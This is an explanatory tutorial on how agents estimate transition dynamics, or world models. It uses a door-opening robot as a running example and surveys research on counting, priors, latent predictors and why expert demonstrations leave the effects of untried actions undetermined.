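# Learning world models from interaction: what an agent can infer about transition dynamics, and what carries over to new situations

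## What a transition model is and how it is estimated

A transition model gives the probability of each situation that could come next, given the agent's current situation and the action it takes. A programmer can write a chess program's model directly from the rules of the game. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to estimate its model from experience, because nobody has written down how each door and drawer responds. A model learned this way is a world model, and agents use it mainly for planning, to compare several courses of action before committing to one.

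In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that computer-vision researchers often use "world model" to mean a video generator, while researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn to act from reward) use it to mean learned transition structure. At its core, they write, a world model predicts the next state from a current state and an action. This is the sense that matters for planning.

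### Origins and present forms

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives in the model before acting. He compared this model to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that reproduces the height of the tide even though it looks nothing like the sea.

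Dyna, a program Sutton described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), recorded what each move did in a maze of 6 by 9 cells and practised on those records between real moves. With 100 imagined moves for every real one, it had generally found the best route by its fourth trip from start to goal. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used neural networks instead of tables, and credited the key concepts to a series of papers from 1990 to 2015. They collected 10,000 runs of a car-racing game played with random actions, then trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers and another to predict the 32 numbers for the next frame. A controller with 867 parameters, which used those networks' outputs, averaged 906 points in the game, which counts as solved at 900.

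The world models of 2026 mostly follow one of two designs. Pixel-generating models such as Genie and DIAMOND produce the next image, so a person can steer through the result like a video game. Latent-space models compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next latent state without generating an image. In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, Columbia University computer scientist Yunzhu Li explains that a pixel model has to rebuild the whole image even when only a small part changes, but people can look at the image and see what went wrong. Li would not count a video generator such as OpenAI's Sora as a world model, because its training videos include no record of actions, so it cannot predict what a different action would have led to.

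### The vocabulary, with a door

Suppose a robot has to learn to open doors and can watch an expert, meaning an agent that already performs well and whose recordings, choices or answers the robot can use. The expert repeatedly approaches the same closed door.

A *state* is a description of the situation that contains everything needed to predict what an action will do. For the door this might include whether it is closed, whether someone has bolted it, which side the hinges are on and where the robot's hand is. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as push or pull. The *transition distribution* gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s:

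P(s' | s, a) = Pr(next state = s', given current state = s and action = a)

For any fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. If pushing opens the closed door nine times out of ten, then P(open | closed, push) = 0.9 and P(closed | closed, push) = 0.1.

It is hard to include "everything" in a state, as the definition requires. For example, a robot's camera cannot see a bolt on the far side of a door. If the robot's description leaves out the bolt, "closed" covers two states, bolted and unbolted, and the success rate of pushing will depend on how often the door is bolted. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) starts from this harder case, in which the agent receives only partial observations and has to infer the rest from its past observations and actions.

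A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. It may involve chance, such as pushing 95% of the time and pulling otherwise. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the training data, so for recordings of an expert it is the expert's own. Zhu points out that large datasets often mix several behaviour policies because they pool recordings from different people, robots and programs. *Coverage* means which state-action pairs occur in the training data, and how often. The behaviour policy controls coverage, and if it never takes an action in some state, that pair will be missing however long the recording runs. States, actions or combinations that are rare or absent in the data are *off-distribution*.

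Once an agent has a world model, it can use a *planner*, a procedure that searches for good actions by trying them in the model. The planner does this with *rollouts*, sequences of predictions in which each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. For example, the model might predict that pushing a door opens it, and then that walking forward from there leads to the next room. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. The distinction is useful because errors can grow with each step of a rollout.

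### Counting

The expert pushes the closed door 200 times and it opens 180 times. The natural estimate of P(open | closed, push) is 180/200 = 0.9, and there is a standard justification for it, *maximum likelihood*: choose the value that makes the recorded data most probable. Call the unknown probability p. If the attempts are independent, a record with 180 openings and 20 failures has probability

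p¹⁸⁰ × (1 − p)²⁰

The logarithm of this expression is 180 log p + 20 log(1 − p). Its slope, 180/p − 20/(1 − p), is zero at exactly p = 0.9. The same argument works for any number of states and actions. Write N(s, a) for the number of times action a occurs in state s, and N(s, a, s') for the number of those times that s' followed. Then

estimate of P(s' | s, a) = N(s, a, s') / N(s, a)

An estimate of 0.9 from 200 pushes has a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, of √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 0.02. The true probability therefore probably lies between 0.86 and 0.94. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of pushes, so halving it would take 800 pushes.

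The formula holds only if the 200 attempts are independent and start from the same state. If the door sticks in damp weather and all 20 failures happened on one wet day, the uncertainty is larger than 0.02, and the state should have included the weather.

The expert never pulled the door, so N(closed, pull) = 0 and the counting formula gives 0/0. With no successes and no failures, the likelihood is p⁰ × (1 − p)⁰ = 1 for every p, where p is the probability that pulling opens the door, so the data are consistent with any value from 0 to 1. Two million more pushes would nearly eliminate the uncertainty about pushing but leave the uncertainty about pulling unchanged.

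### What a prior adds

A Bayesian learner does produce a number for pulling. It begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it on the data. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which behaves like a stock of imagined earlier attempts. A prior worth 8 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures, combined with the 180 and 20 real ones, gives an average estimate of 188/210. Here are three priors, each applied to both actions:

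| Imagined successes and failures | Estimate for pushing (200 tries) | Estimate for pulling (0 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.896 | 0.5 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.895 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.867 | 0.2 |

Changing the prior moves the estimate for pushing by at most 0.03, but it moves the estimate for pulling by 0.6, because with no data on pulling, the estimate is just the prior.

The 0.5 in the first row is an estimate made before any pulls. A door that opened on 500 of 1,000 pulls would also get 0.5, and a planner that looks only at the average would treat the two alike. The standard deviation of the full distribution is 0.29 before any pulls, but about 0.016 after those 1,000. A learner that keeps the whole distribution can therefore distinguish a door it has never tried from one that it has found to open about half the time.

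Dyna needed an entry for every action, so Sutton had it assume that an action it had never tried earned no reward and left the state unchanged. In the door example, this makes the model certain that pulling does nothing. Sutton did not expect the assumption to be true, and the version of Dyna that made it also gave a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time, so that the program would test the assumption.

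Related experience gives better priors. A robot that has pulled 500 other doors can start from their average for a new door. But it then has to judge that the new door is like the others, and no number of pulls on the new door can confirm that.

### How the required data grow

A table needs a separate distribution for every state-action pair, so with S states and A actions there are S × A distributions to estimate, each with up to S possible outcomes. Estimating a pair's success rate with a standard error of 0.02 takes 225 tries if the true rate is 0.9, and 625 if it is 0.5, the worst case.

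This is manageable for a small problem. Sutton's maze had at most 54 × 4 = 216 pairs, and one try of each was enough because each move always had the same result. But suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe the door robot's situation, such as whether the door is bolted and whether it is heavy. That makes 1,024 states and, with five actions, 5,120 pairs. Trying each pair 200 times takes about a million attempts. Each further fact doubles the total, so twenty facts bring it to about a billion.

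Even these figures hold only if the attempts are spread evenly across state-action pairs. If the behaviour policy reaches a certain pair once in 1,000 steps, collecting 200 examples of it takes 200,000 steps.

Counting fails entirely when the states are camera images. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and no two photographs of a door will match on all of them. Almost every state in the record therefore occurs only once, and every state the robot meets later has a count of zero.

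### From counts to neural networks

A neural network avoids this problem by replacing the table with a function. Its weights are shared across all inputs, so adjusting them after one recorded push also changes the predictions for other images, and the network can make predictions for images that have never occurred before. Zhu writes the standard training goal as choosing the weights that maximise the summed log-probability of each recorded outcome, given the history and the action. This is maximum likelihood again, and applying it to a table with a free entry for every pair gives the counting formula.

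*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is a compact example of a transition model in a latent space. Its *encoder*, with about 5 million parameters, turns a camera frame into a latent state of 192 numbers. Its *predictor*, with about 10 million parameters, takes the latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. On some tasks, the predictor also receives the two previous frames. Without the action as an input, it could only learn what usually comes next.

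Training uses recorded triples of frame, action and next frame. The encoder processes both frames, and the predictor estimates the encoding of the second frame from the first frame and the action. The loss is the squared distance between the estimated and actual encodings, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce it.

On its own this loss has a trivial solution. If the encoder maps every image to the same 192 numbers, prediction is perfect and the model is useless. Researchers call this *collapse*. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second term, SIGReg, which penalises the encoder unless the latent states, taken together, are spread out like a round, bell-shaped cloud. It checks this along 1,024 random directions. The complete loss is

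loss = ‖predicted latent − actual latent‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg

Under suitable conditions, minimizing a loss of this kind provably recovers the world's underlying variables up to a linear transformation. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) starts from this result.

To plan, LeWorldModel encodes an image of the goal, draws 300 random action sequences and predicts the outcome of each. It keeps the 30 that end nearest to the goal in latent space and draws new sequences around them, repeating this for up to 30 rounds. The agent then carries out the best 25-step plan, observes the result and replans. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier system. Planning was up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, which uses a much larger pretrained image encoder. LeWorldModel did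 worse than both on the simplest task, walking between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the recordings for that task had too little variety for the SIGReg term to work well.

The tests behind these results stay close to the training data, which were 20,000 expert episodes for Push-T and recordings of simple scripted or trained policies for the other tasks. Each test started from a point in a recorded episode and used a state from a little later in the same episode as the goal, which guarantees that the goal is reachable. The success rates are therefore good evidence about situations like those in the training data but weak evidence about others. Maes and colleagues list the need for sufficient coverage in the training data as a limitation. A follow-up paper, *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), applies the method outside simulation,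 to recordings from real outdoor robots.

### What squared error recovers

*VJEPA* (2026) explains what minimising squared error means in probabilistic terms for latent-space models. If the next latent state follows a bell curve of fixed width centred on the prediction, the log-probability of the actual outcome is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the prediction. Minimising squared error is then maximum likelihood estimation for a model that can change only the centre of the distribution, whereas counting does not fix the distribution's shape in advance.

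The door shows the cost. Let the outcome be the angle of the door after a push: 90 degrees if it opened, 0 if it stayed shut. A model that has to output one angle y has an average squared error of

0.9 × (90 − y)² + 0.1 × (0 − y)²

The slope of this expression is zero at y = 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81, so the best prediction under squared error is 81 degrees, a position the door never takes. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of two equally likely outcomes, where the best prediction is the midpoint, and gives the general result that squared error leads to the average of the possible outcomes, whatever their distribution. Absolute error leads to the median instead. For this door the median is 90 degrees, so the prediction would not reflect the 20 failures.

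A planner that relies on the average outcome can overestimate or underestimate a route. Suppose the robot needs an opening of 60 degrees to get through. If the model predicts 81 degrees, the planner expects the robot to pass every time, but the real door stays shut on one push in ten. If a stiffer door opens on half of all pushes, the model predicts 45 degrees and the planner rejects a route that works half the time. The lost information can't be recovered from the trained model, because a door that always stopped at 81 degrees would produce the same model.

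Predicting the average loses no information when the target is a single yes-or-no value. If open is coded as 1 and shut as 0, the average of 0.9 is the probability of open, so squared error recovers the full distribution. Averaging fails when the target is a richer description, such as an angle, an image or a latent state, and the average of two valid descriptions matches no possible outcome. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) gives the example of two routes round an obstacle, whose average runs straight through it.

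A single predicted outcome is enough when the observed history and the action determine what happens next, according to *Branch-JEPA* (2026). It is not enough when another agent's intentions, a hidden part of the scene or chance leave several outcomes possible. Simulated block-pushing is probably close to the first case, while a door with an unseen bolt is an example of the second.

The remedy is to have the predictor output a distribution. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in 2018 with a weighted mixture of bell curves, reasoning that many environments involve chance. *Branch-JEPA* outputs a fixed number of weighted candidate next states and never averages them. Porcher and colleagues use flow matching, which turns random noise step by step into one possible next state, so repeated runs can give different outcomes. They tested it in a toy world where two shapes bounce around a box and, at each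 wall, either rebound normally or reverse with equal probability. Because they can list every possible future in this world, they can check whether each predicted future is valid and whether the model misses any.

All of these methods represent randomness more accurately for state-action pairs that occur in the data, but none supplies an outcome for pulling, because the expert never pulled.

### Two kinds of new situation

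An agent goes beyond its data when it pulls a familiar door for the first time. A robot in a new building will do so in other ways. People use the phrase "new situation" for two quite different ways of going beyond the data.

Sometimes the situation is a new combination of familiar factors. Suppose the training data contain heavy doors with lever handles and light doors with round knobs, and the robot now faces a heavy door with a round knob. If it has learned separately how much force a heavy door needs and how a knob releases the latch, it can combine the two. This assumes that weight has the same effect whatever the handle, which can be false. For example, a knob may slip out of a gripper that is pulling as hard as a heavy door requires. Still, Craik expected such assumptions to work fairly often, because complicated physical things are combinations of a few basic kinds of unit, so the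 same regularities recur.

In other cases the situation involves a factor or rule that the learner has never encountered, as when the robot reaches its first sliding door or a door that opens only to a key card. Recombining what it knows about weights and knobs will not produce the right prediction, so it needs new evidence and possibly a new variable in the model. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of capability for this case, in which the agent has to revise the model itself because predictions keep failing and replanning inside the existing model does not help.

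A table of counts does not distinguish these cases, since both have a count of zero. The distinction depends on how a person or a training procedure has divided the state into factors. A sliding door is wholly new if the factors are weight and handle, but it may be a combination of familiar parts if direction of movement is a factor and the training data includes some drawers.

### Data where there is coverage, assumptions elsewhere

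If a world model fits the expert's 200 pushes, changing only its predictions for pulling leaves the probability of every recorded transition the same, so the likelihood and training loss do not change. Testing on held-out recordings would not detect the change either, because they come from the same expert and contain no pulls. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the general version as a standard result of causal inference, which is that learning only to predict observed transitions does not determine what alternative actions would do unless interventions or further assumptions are added.

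In a table, a state and action that never occurred together in the data show up as an empty row. If a neural network's training data never included pulling the closed door, the network still returns 192 numbers for "pull", in the same format as for "push", and nothing marks them as a guess. The numbers depend on the architecture, the starting weights and what the network learned from other doors and actions. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) describes a household version of the problem, in which a model of this type memorises where the fridge stood in its training recordings, for instance to the robot's right.

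Training data determine a world model's predictions only for the situations they cover. Every other prediction depends on an assumption, whether written down as a prior, built into a list of factors, or left implicit in the design of a network.

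## Learning from recordings of an expert

Researchers often train a robot's world model on recordings of an expert doing a task well. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyGoal* that the expert's actions in such recordings are closely tied to the states in which they occur. A model can then predict the recorded outcomes accurately without learning how the actions affected them.

### How the action drops out

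Write T(s' | s, a) for the true transition distribution and π(a | s) for the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. Someone who can see the state but not the action can still predict the next state, by averaging over what the expert might do:

T^π(s' | s) = ∫ T(s' | s, a) π(a | s) da

The integral runs over all actions and becomes a sum when there are only a few. Suppose pulling never opens the door, and the expert pushes 95% of the time and pulls otherwise. Then T^π(open | closed) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855. This number depends on the expert as well as the door. If the expert pulled half the time, it would be 0.45 for the same door.

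If the expert always takes the same action π(s) in state s, the average over actions has only one term, so T^π(s' | s) = T(s' | s, π(s)). Every action recorded in state s is π(s), so T^π and T give the same probability for every recorded step. The recordings are therefore exactly as likely under T^π, which ignores the action, as under the true model T.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained to predict success or failure from an expert's recordings can ignore the recorded action without increasing its training loss. For any predictor f(s, a), the function h(s) = f(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the expert's action in state s, has the same loss. They add that this proves only that training permits the shortcut, and that a network may still learn what actions do from related states. Nam and colleagues did find that trained models react less to a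 changed action in regions where the expert's goal dictates the expert's action.

Once the expert's actions vary, ignoring them has a cost. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that for any mix of actions, the smallest possible cost is the mutual information between action and outcome. This is the amount by which knowing the action raises the average log-probability of what happens. For the door, in natural logarithms, it comes to:

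| Mix of actions | Best prediction of "open" without the action | Average log-probability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always push | 0.9 | 0 |
| Push 95%, pull 5% | 0.855 | 0.105 |
| Push 50%, pull 50% | 0.45 | 0.526 |

If the expert always pushes, a model can ignore the action without increasing its training loss. But a planner compares pushing with pulling, so it uses the model on something closer to the 50–50 mix, where ignoring the action can cause large errors.

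### An example with numbers

Let z be the gap in centimetres between the robot's gripper and the door handle, negative if the gripper has gone past the handle. An action a moves the gripper, and the true rule for the next gap is z' = z + a. The expert closes half the gap at each step, so a = −0.5z, and the recordings show gaps of 8, 4, 2 and 1 cm. In every recorded step, z' = 0.5z.

Consider all models of the form z' = αz + βa, where β is the effect of the action. Substituting the expert's rule gives z' = (α − 0.5β)z, so any model with α − 0.5β = 0.5 fits the recordings perfectly. Here are three of them, starting from a gap of 8 cm:

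| Model | Prediction for the expert's action, a = −4 | Prediction for a = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| True rule: z' = z + a | 4 | 0 |
| Action does nothing: z' = 0.5z | 4 | 4 |
| Action works backwards: z' = −a | 4 | 8 |

To reach the handle in one step, a planner should choose a = −8. With the model in which the action does nothing, the planner rates every choice as equally good. With the backwards model, it chooses a = 0 and the gripper stays where it is. Recording the same expert for longer would not help, because every new step would also satisfy a = −0.5z.

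Now suppose the expert slips once and plays a = −3 at a gap of 8 cm, and the gap becomes 5 cm. The do-nothing model predicts 4 cm and the backwards model predicts 3 cm. The only linear model that fits both this step and the earlier ones has α = 1 and β = 1. If the world contains no other randomness, one such deviation is enough to identify α and β.

In practice, outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the action, say by about 0.5 cm. If the expert plays a = −0.5z + e, where e is a random deviation with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimated β after n steps is roughly 0.5/(σ√n). With 200 steps and σ = 1 cm, the estimate is precise, with a standard error of 0.035. With σ = 0.1 cm the standard error is 0.35, and with σ = 0.02 cm it is about 1.8, too large to tell an action that works from one that does nothing or works backwards. With σ = 0.1 cm, it would take 100 times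 as many steps to match the precision of σ = 1 cm.

The mistake barely raises the training loss. A model with α − 0.5β = 0.5 but the wrong β has an extra prediction error of (1 − β)e, which raises its average squared error by (1 − β)²σ². For the do-nothing model and σ = 0.1 cm, that adds 0.01 cm² to an unavoidable 0.25 cm². If a planner tries actions that differ from the expert's by about 1 cm, the same model's extra squared error is about 1 cm², 100 times larger.

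### How much variation is enough

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a general version of this result for a model that also has to work out the state from its observations. They assume that the state z is a list of numbers that changes according to

z' = Az + Ba + ξ

where A and B are unknown matrices and ξ is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, independent of the state and action. The state has a standard Gaussian distribution at every step. The state and action are jointly Gaussian, which means that the expert's action is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian variation. The learner does not see z. It sees x = g(z), where g may be a complicated distortion but must be invertible, so that each observation corresponds to exactly one state.

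The learner trains an encoder and a predictor by minimising squared error, as LeWorldModel does. The encoder's outputs must follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which LeWorldModel's SIGReg term encourages but does not enforce exactly. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the predictor is continuous and flexible enough to output the correct average.

Whether the learner can recover the effect of actions depends on the margin

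ρ_tr = λ_min(E[Cov(a | z)])

Cov(a | z) is the covariance matrix of the action with the state held fixed, and E averages it over states. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the variance in the direction where the action varies least. It measures *conditional action variation*, which is how much the recorded action varies when the state is held fixed. ρ_tr can be zero even when every part of the action varies. For example, if the expert sometimes pushes harder than usual but always twists its wrist in exact proportion, ρ_tr is zero, and we cannot tell from the recordings which of the two movements opened the door.

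Recovering the state itself depends on a separate margin:

γ_rep = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)², where R = Cov(Az + Ba)

Each eigenvalue of R is the share of the next state's variance, along one direction, that the current state and action predict. The encoder could output a nonlinear function of the state, such as the square of a coordinate, instead of the state itself. Zhang and colleagues show that the predictable share of any such function is at most λ_max². If the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.5, the margin γ_rep is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, so both true directions are more predictable than any nonlinear alternative and the encoder with the lowest error must use them. If the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is negative and the guarantee no longer holds.

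When both margins are positive, every encoder and predictor that reach the minimum loss recover the true state up to a rotation or reflection Q. In these rotated coordinates, y = Qz, the predictor is

F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

for every state and action, including ones that never occurred in training.

That guarantee requires the exact minimum, which real training does not reach. For any small δ, Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose error on the expert's behaviour is only δ above the minimum, but whose error is δ/ρ_tr on actions that vary around the expert's with variance 1. If the expert's random variation has standard deviation σ in every direction, then ρ_tr = σ², so σ = 0.1 gives the same factor of 100 as in the gripper example. This construction shows that a nearly perfect model can be this bad, but not that a trained network will be, and it sets no upper limit on the error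 of nearly perfect models.

If σ = 0, the expert's rule is a = Kz for some matrix K, and the recordings determine only the sum A + BK. In the gripper example, this sum is 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

Control engineers have long had a similar requirement, called *persistent excitation*, that the inputs to a system vary enough for the data to determine how it responds. In a common formal version, an input sequence is persistently exciting of order 2 if no fixed linear relation always holds between one input and the next. The expert's gripper movements fail this test because each is exactly half the one before. As Zhang and colleagues note, the older theory assumes that the engineer can measure the state directly, so it does not cover an encoder that has to find the state first.

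They tested their results in simulations with two-dimensional states and actions, hiding the states behind four nonlinear distortions, one of them a spiral. Each run used 100,000 transitions, and they repeated every setting five times. To test γ_rep, they held ρ_tr at 1 and made the less predictable state direction progressively easier to predict. Errors fell smoothly, even where γ_rep crossed zero, so a positive margin is sufficient but apparently not necessary.

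The researchers tested ρ_tr by raising σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of actions constant. The recorded actions varied as widely at σ = 0 as at σ = 1, but at σ = 0 the state determined each one. The model at σ = 0 predicted accurately for the expert's own actions but badly for others, and its estimates of A and B were both wrong. The predictions and estimates improved as σ rose. A planner then chose among 210 six-step action sequences. It often ended far from its goal when σ was low and almost exactly on it when σ was high.

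These simulations satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design, but a real door would not. If the camera cannot see a bolt, the observation is not invertible. A latch is not linear, since turning the handle does nothing until it has turned far enough to release the door. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and covers only the average next state, not the full distribution.

The theorem's most generous assumption is probably that the expert's actions have Gaussian variation, because Gaussian variation of any size eventually produces every possible action. A person who pushes a little harder on some days than others never ends up pulling, so the recordings show the effect of pushing harder or softer but not of pulling. Yu proves that recordings can mislead even when they contain every action, if the expert is reacting to something the recordings omit.

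### Evidence from robots

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested how well six models follow actions. Each model takes camera images and a sequence of robot-arm movements and generates a video of the result. They trained each model on expert recordings of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, then gave it 1,750 test queries. Some queries repeated the expert's actions. The rest used the expert's actions from a different starting state, slightly altered versions of them, actions chosen by a trained policy, or actions sampled from the arms' full feasible range. The researchers also ran each query in the simulator to find out what should have happened.

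Another network extracted the path of the grippers from each video, and the score was the error between that path and the one in the simulator. The error is in metres and includes a contribution from errors in orientation. Videos in which the arm blurred, broke up or disappeared got a fixed penalty. All six models did worse on actions the expert had not taken, by 0.022 to 0.048 m. Without the penalty the gap was 0.010 to 0.035 m, so part of it came from videos that failed to show the arm properly and part from plausible videos of the wrong movement.

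Chen and colleagues then trained the same models on a broader range of actions, with the same number of training steps. These are the errors over all the queries, including the penalty:

| Model | Expert recordings only | Broader actions |
|---|---|---|
| CtrlWorld | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos3 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| DreamDojo | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Motus | 0.071 | 0.037 |
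| LingBotVA | 0.057 | 0.045 |

The error fell by between 19% and 48%. The broader training data contained the same four kinds of non-expert action as the test, so this result is evidence that coverage helps, but weaker evidence that the models can handle kinds of action missing from their training.

Data can also be arranged to make the effect of an action easier to learn. Chen and colleagues' WorldSync trains on pairs of runs that start from the same image and continue with different actions. An extra loss term penalises the model when the difference between its two predictions does not match the real difference. On ten of the tasks, broader data alone cut the error from 0.035 to 0.026, and adding this term cut it to 0.021. On four real-robot tasks, policies that practised in WorldSync did better by 12 to 24 percentage points than policies that practised in a CtrlWorld trained only on expert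 data. Each task had 25 trials, so the smallest gap is three trials.

A planner also needs to predict whether a sequence of actions will succeed. Xu and colleagues collected 484 failed action sequences from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They used these to test Cosmos Policy, a robot model that outputs a value for how well a sequence will go, after further training on its official data. The model gave 80% of the failures a value above 0.5. Its average value was 0.602 for the failures and 0.605 for the corresponding successes, so the values barely distinguished the two. The 2,000 recordings in its training data included 300 failed attempts.

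Their repair, CureWM, takes successful demonstrations, keeps the first part of each one unchanged, and then alters the actions, for example by loosening the grip or tilting the wrist, at several levels of severity. The researchers ran every altered sequence to see whether it failed, then trained the model further on 242 failures and 580 altered sequences that still succeeded. The reasoning follows from their proof about the shortcut. Suppose two recordings share a state but differ in both action and outcome. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success, so its best choice is 0.5, which gives a total loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for the pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring that loss close to zero.

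After the repair, the share of failures that the model rated above 0.5 fell to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained versions. In the main version, the gap between the average values of successes and failures grew from 0.003 to 0.282. Some of the change came from the model giving lower ratings in general, since it wrongly rated 38% of successes as failures, up from 31%. In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, a video model's predictions for failing actions looked more like success than failure in 27 of 30 cases without the repair and 10 of 30 with it.

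In a comparison with 140 failures of each kind, failures from altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between successes and failures, while failures from the robot's own policy produced a gap of only 0.014. This would be expected if the model learns most from different actions in the same situation, although Xu and colleagues caution that the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures. The test was also limited, since only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations absent from the official training data. After the repair, the model still did no better than chance on one of the four groups of tasks, and the robot's success rate at the tasks did not rise.

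Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, studied planning directly on the block-pushing task Push-T. Pandya reset the simulator to every fourth state in 206 demonstrations and played eight of the expert's actions with random noise added, which produced 48,104 extra transitions. The model learned the effects of actions from these transitions, but was not trained to imitate the noisy actions.

On the expert's actions, the two models had almost the same error, 0.012 with branches and 0.011 without. On random actions, the branches cut the error in the block's predicted position from 0.025 to 0.007. A baseline that predicted the block's motion as if the agent had done nothing had an error of 0.023, so the model trained only on demonstrations did slightly worse than one that ignored the action.

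The branches also improved the ranking of candidate plans. The correlation between the model's ranking of 256 candidates and the true ranking rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and the best planner's average coverage of the target rose from 43.8% to 78.4%. A policy that copied the expert reached 78.3%. Pandya found the same pattern in a simulated door-opening task. Planning succeeded 88.2% of the time when half of the training data came from an expert with random noise in its actions, compared with 78.6% with a noise-free expert, but copying the expert succeeded 98.6% of the time. Better predictions of untried actions improved planning, but did not make it better than imitation on a task the expert had already mastered. Branches require a simulator that can return to any recorded state, which a physical robot cannot do.

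### Recordings without action labels

Many recordings contain no actions at all. A video of someone opening a door shows the hand and the door, but not the motor commands that a robot would need. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Expert State Sequences*, had the learner fill in the missing actions from its own experience. The learner tries actions itself and counts how often each action led from one state to another. Dividing N(s, a, s') by the total over next states gives the transition estimate from the previous section. Dividing the same count by the total over actions gives an *inverse model*, the probability of each action given what changed:

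estimate of P(a | s, s') = N(s, a, s') / Σ_b N(s, b, s')

The learner applies this to each pair of consecutive states in the expert's recording and treats the most probable action as the label. Guo and colleagues used the labels to train a policy that imitated the expert while also learning from reward. In a small taxi-driving game and eight Atari games, this policy learned faster than one trained by the same method without the expert. For the Atari games, they replaced the table with a compact neural version.

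The labels are certain if each action has only one possible outcome and no two actions available in a state lead to the same outcome. In the gripper example, the rule z' = z + a gives a = z' − z, so a learner that knows the rule can calculate the action from any two consecutive gaps.

If two actions have the same effect, no amount of footage can tell them apart. Suppose the robot can push the door with its palm or its forearm, and the recording shows only whether the door is open. Yu derives what an ideal inverse model returns in general:

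P(a | s, s') = π(a | s) T(s' | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) T(s' | s, b)

Here π is the behaviour policy that produced the inverse model's training data. If palm and forearm open the door equally often, the T terms cancel and only π is left. A robot that used its palm in 80% of its trials will then assign "palm" a probability of 80%, even if the expert always used a forearm. This mistake doesn't affect predictions about this door, because both actions have the same effect on it. But the robot will fail if it copies the inferred action and uses its palm on a heavy door that only a forearm can move.

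Chance outcomes can corrupt the transition model as well. Suppose the robot has tried a full push and a gentle nudge equally often, and found that the push opens the door 90% of the time and the nudge 10%. It then watches the expert push 200 times, with 180 openings and 20 failures. If the robot labels each step with the most probable action, it labels every opening "push" and every failure "nudge". From these labels it would estimate that a push always opens the door (180 out of 180) and a nudge never does (0 out of 20). Both estimates are wrong, although the robot already had the correct ones from its own trials.

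Some systems, called *world-action models*, predict a future from the current situation and then use an inverse model to infer the action that goes with it. Yu proves that if such a system learns from expert recordings under ideal conditions and samples from its predictions, its actions have the same distribution as the expert's. This is because averaging the inverse formula over the futures the expert would produce gives back the expert's policy π. The system therefore imitates the expert and never compares the consequences of different actions.

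Action labels help most with learning transitions when the model that produces them can generalize across states. A table can label a step only if the learner has already made the same transition itself, so its labels add little. A network that has learned how a movement shifts the view in one room may be able to label footage from rooms the robot has never entered, which can add new states to the training data. But if the expert always pushes the closed door, the data will contain no examples of pulling it, even if every label is correct.

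## What an expert's choices reveal about actions not taken

An expert that always pushes a closed door leaves no record of what pulling does. But if the expert knows how the door works and wants it open, its never pulling is evidence that pulling works no better than pushing.

Let p be the unknown probability that pulling opens the door. The probability for pushing, estimated from the recordings, is 0.9. Suppose that pushing and pulling take the same effort and that the expert cares only about getting the door open. An expert that always picks the best action would pull if p were above 0.9. This expert pushes, so p is at most 0.9. A learner that began by treating every value of p as equally likely should lower its estimate for pulling from 0.5 to 0.45. One that began with 8 imagined successes and 2 imagined failures should lower its estimate from 0.8 to 0.76.

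These changes are small because a choice shows which of two actions the expert ranks higher, but not by how much. That ranking is still enough for a planner whose goal is also to have the door open.

The bound depends on the penalty for each action. If an open door is worth 1 and the penalty for pulling is c more than the penalty for pushing, the expert's choice to push implies only that p ≤ 0.9 + c. If c is at least 0.1, p could be any probability.

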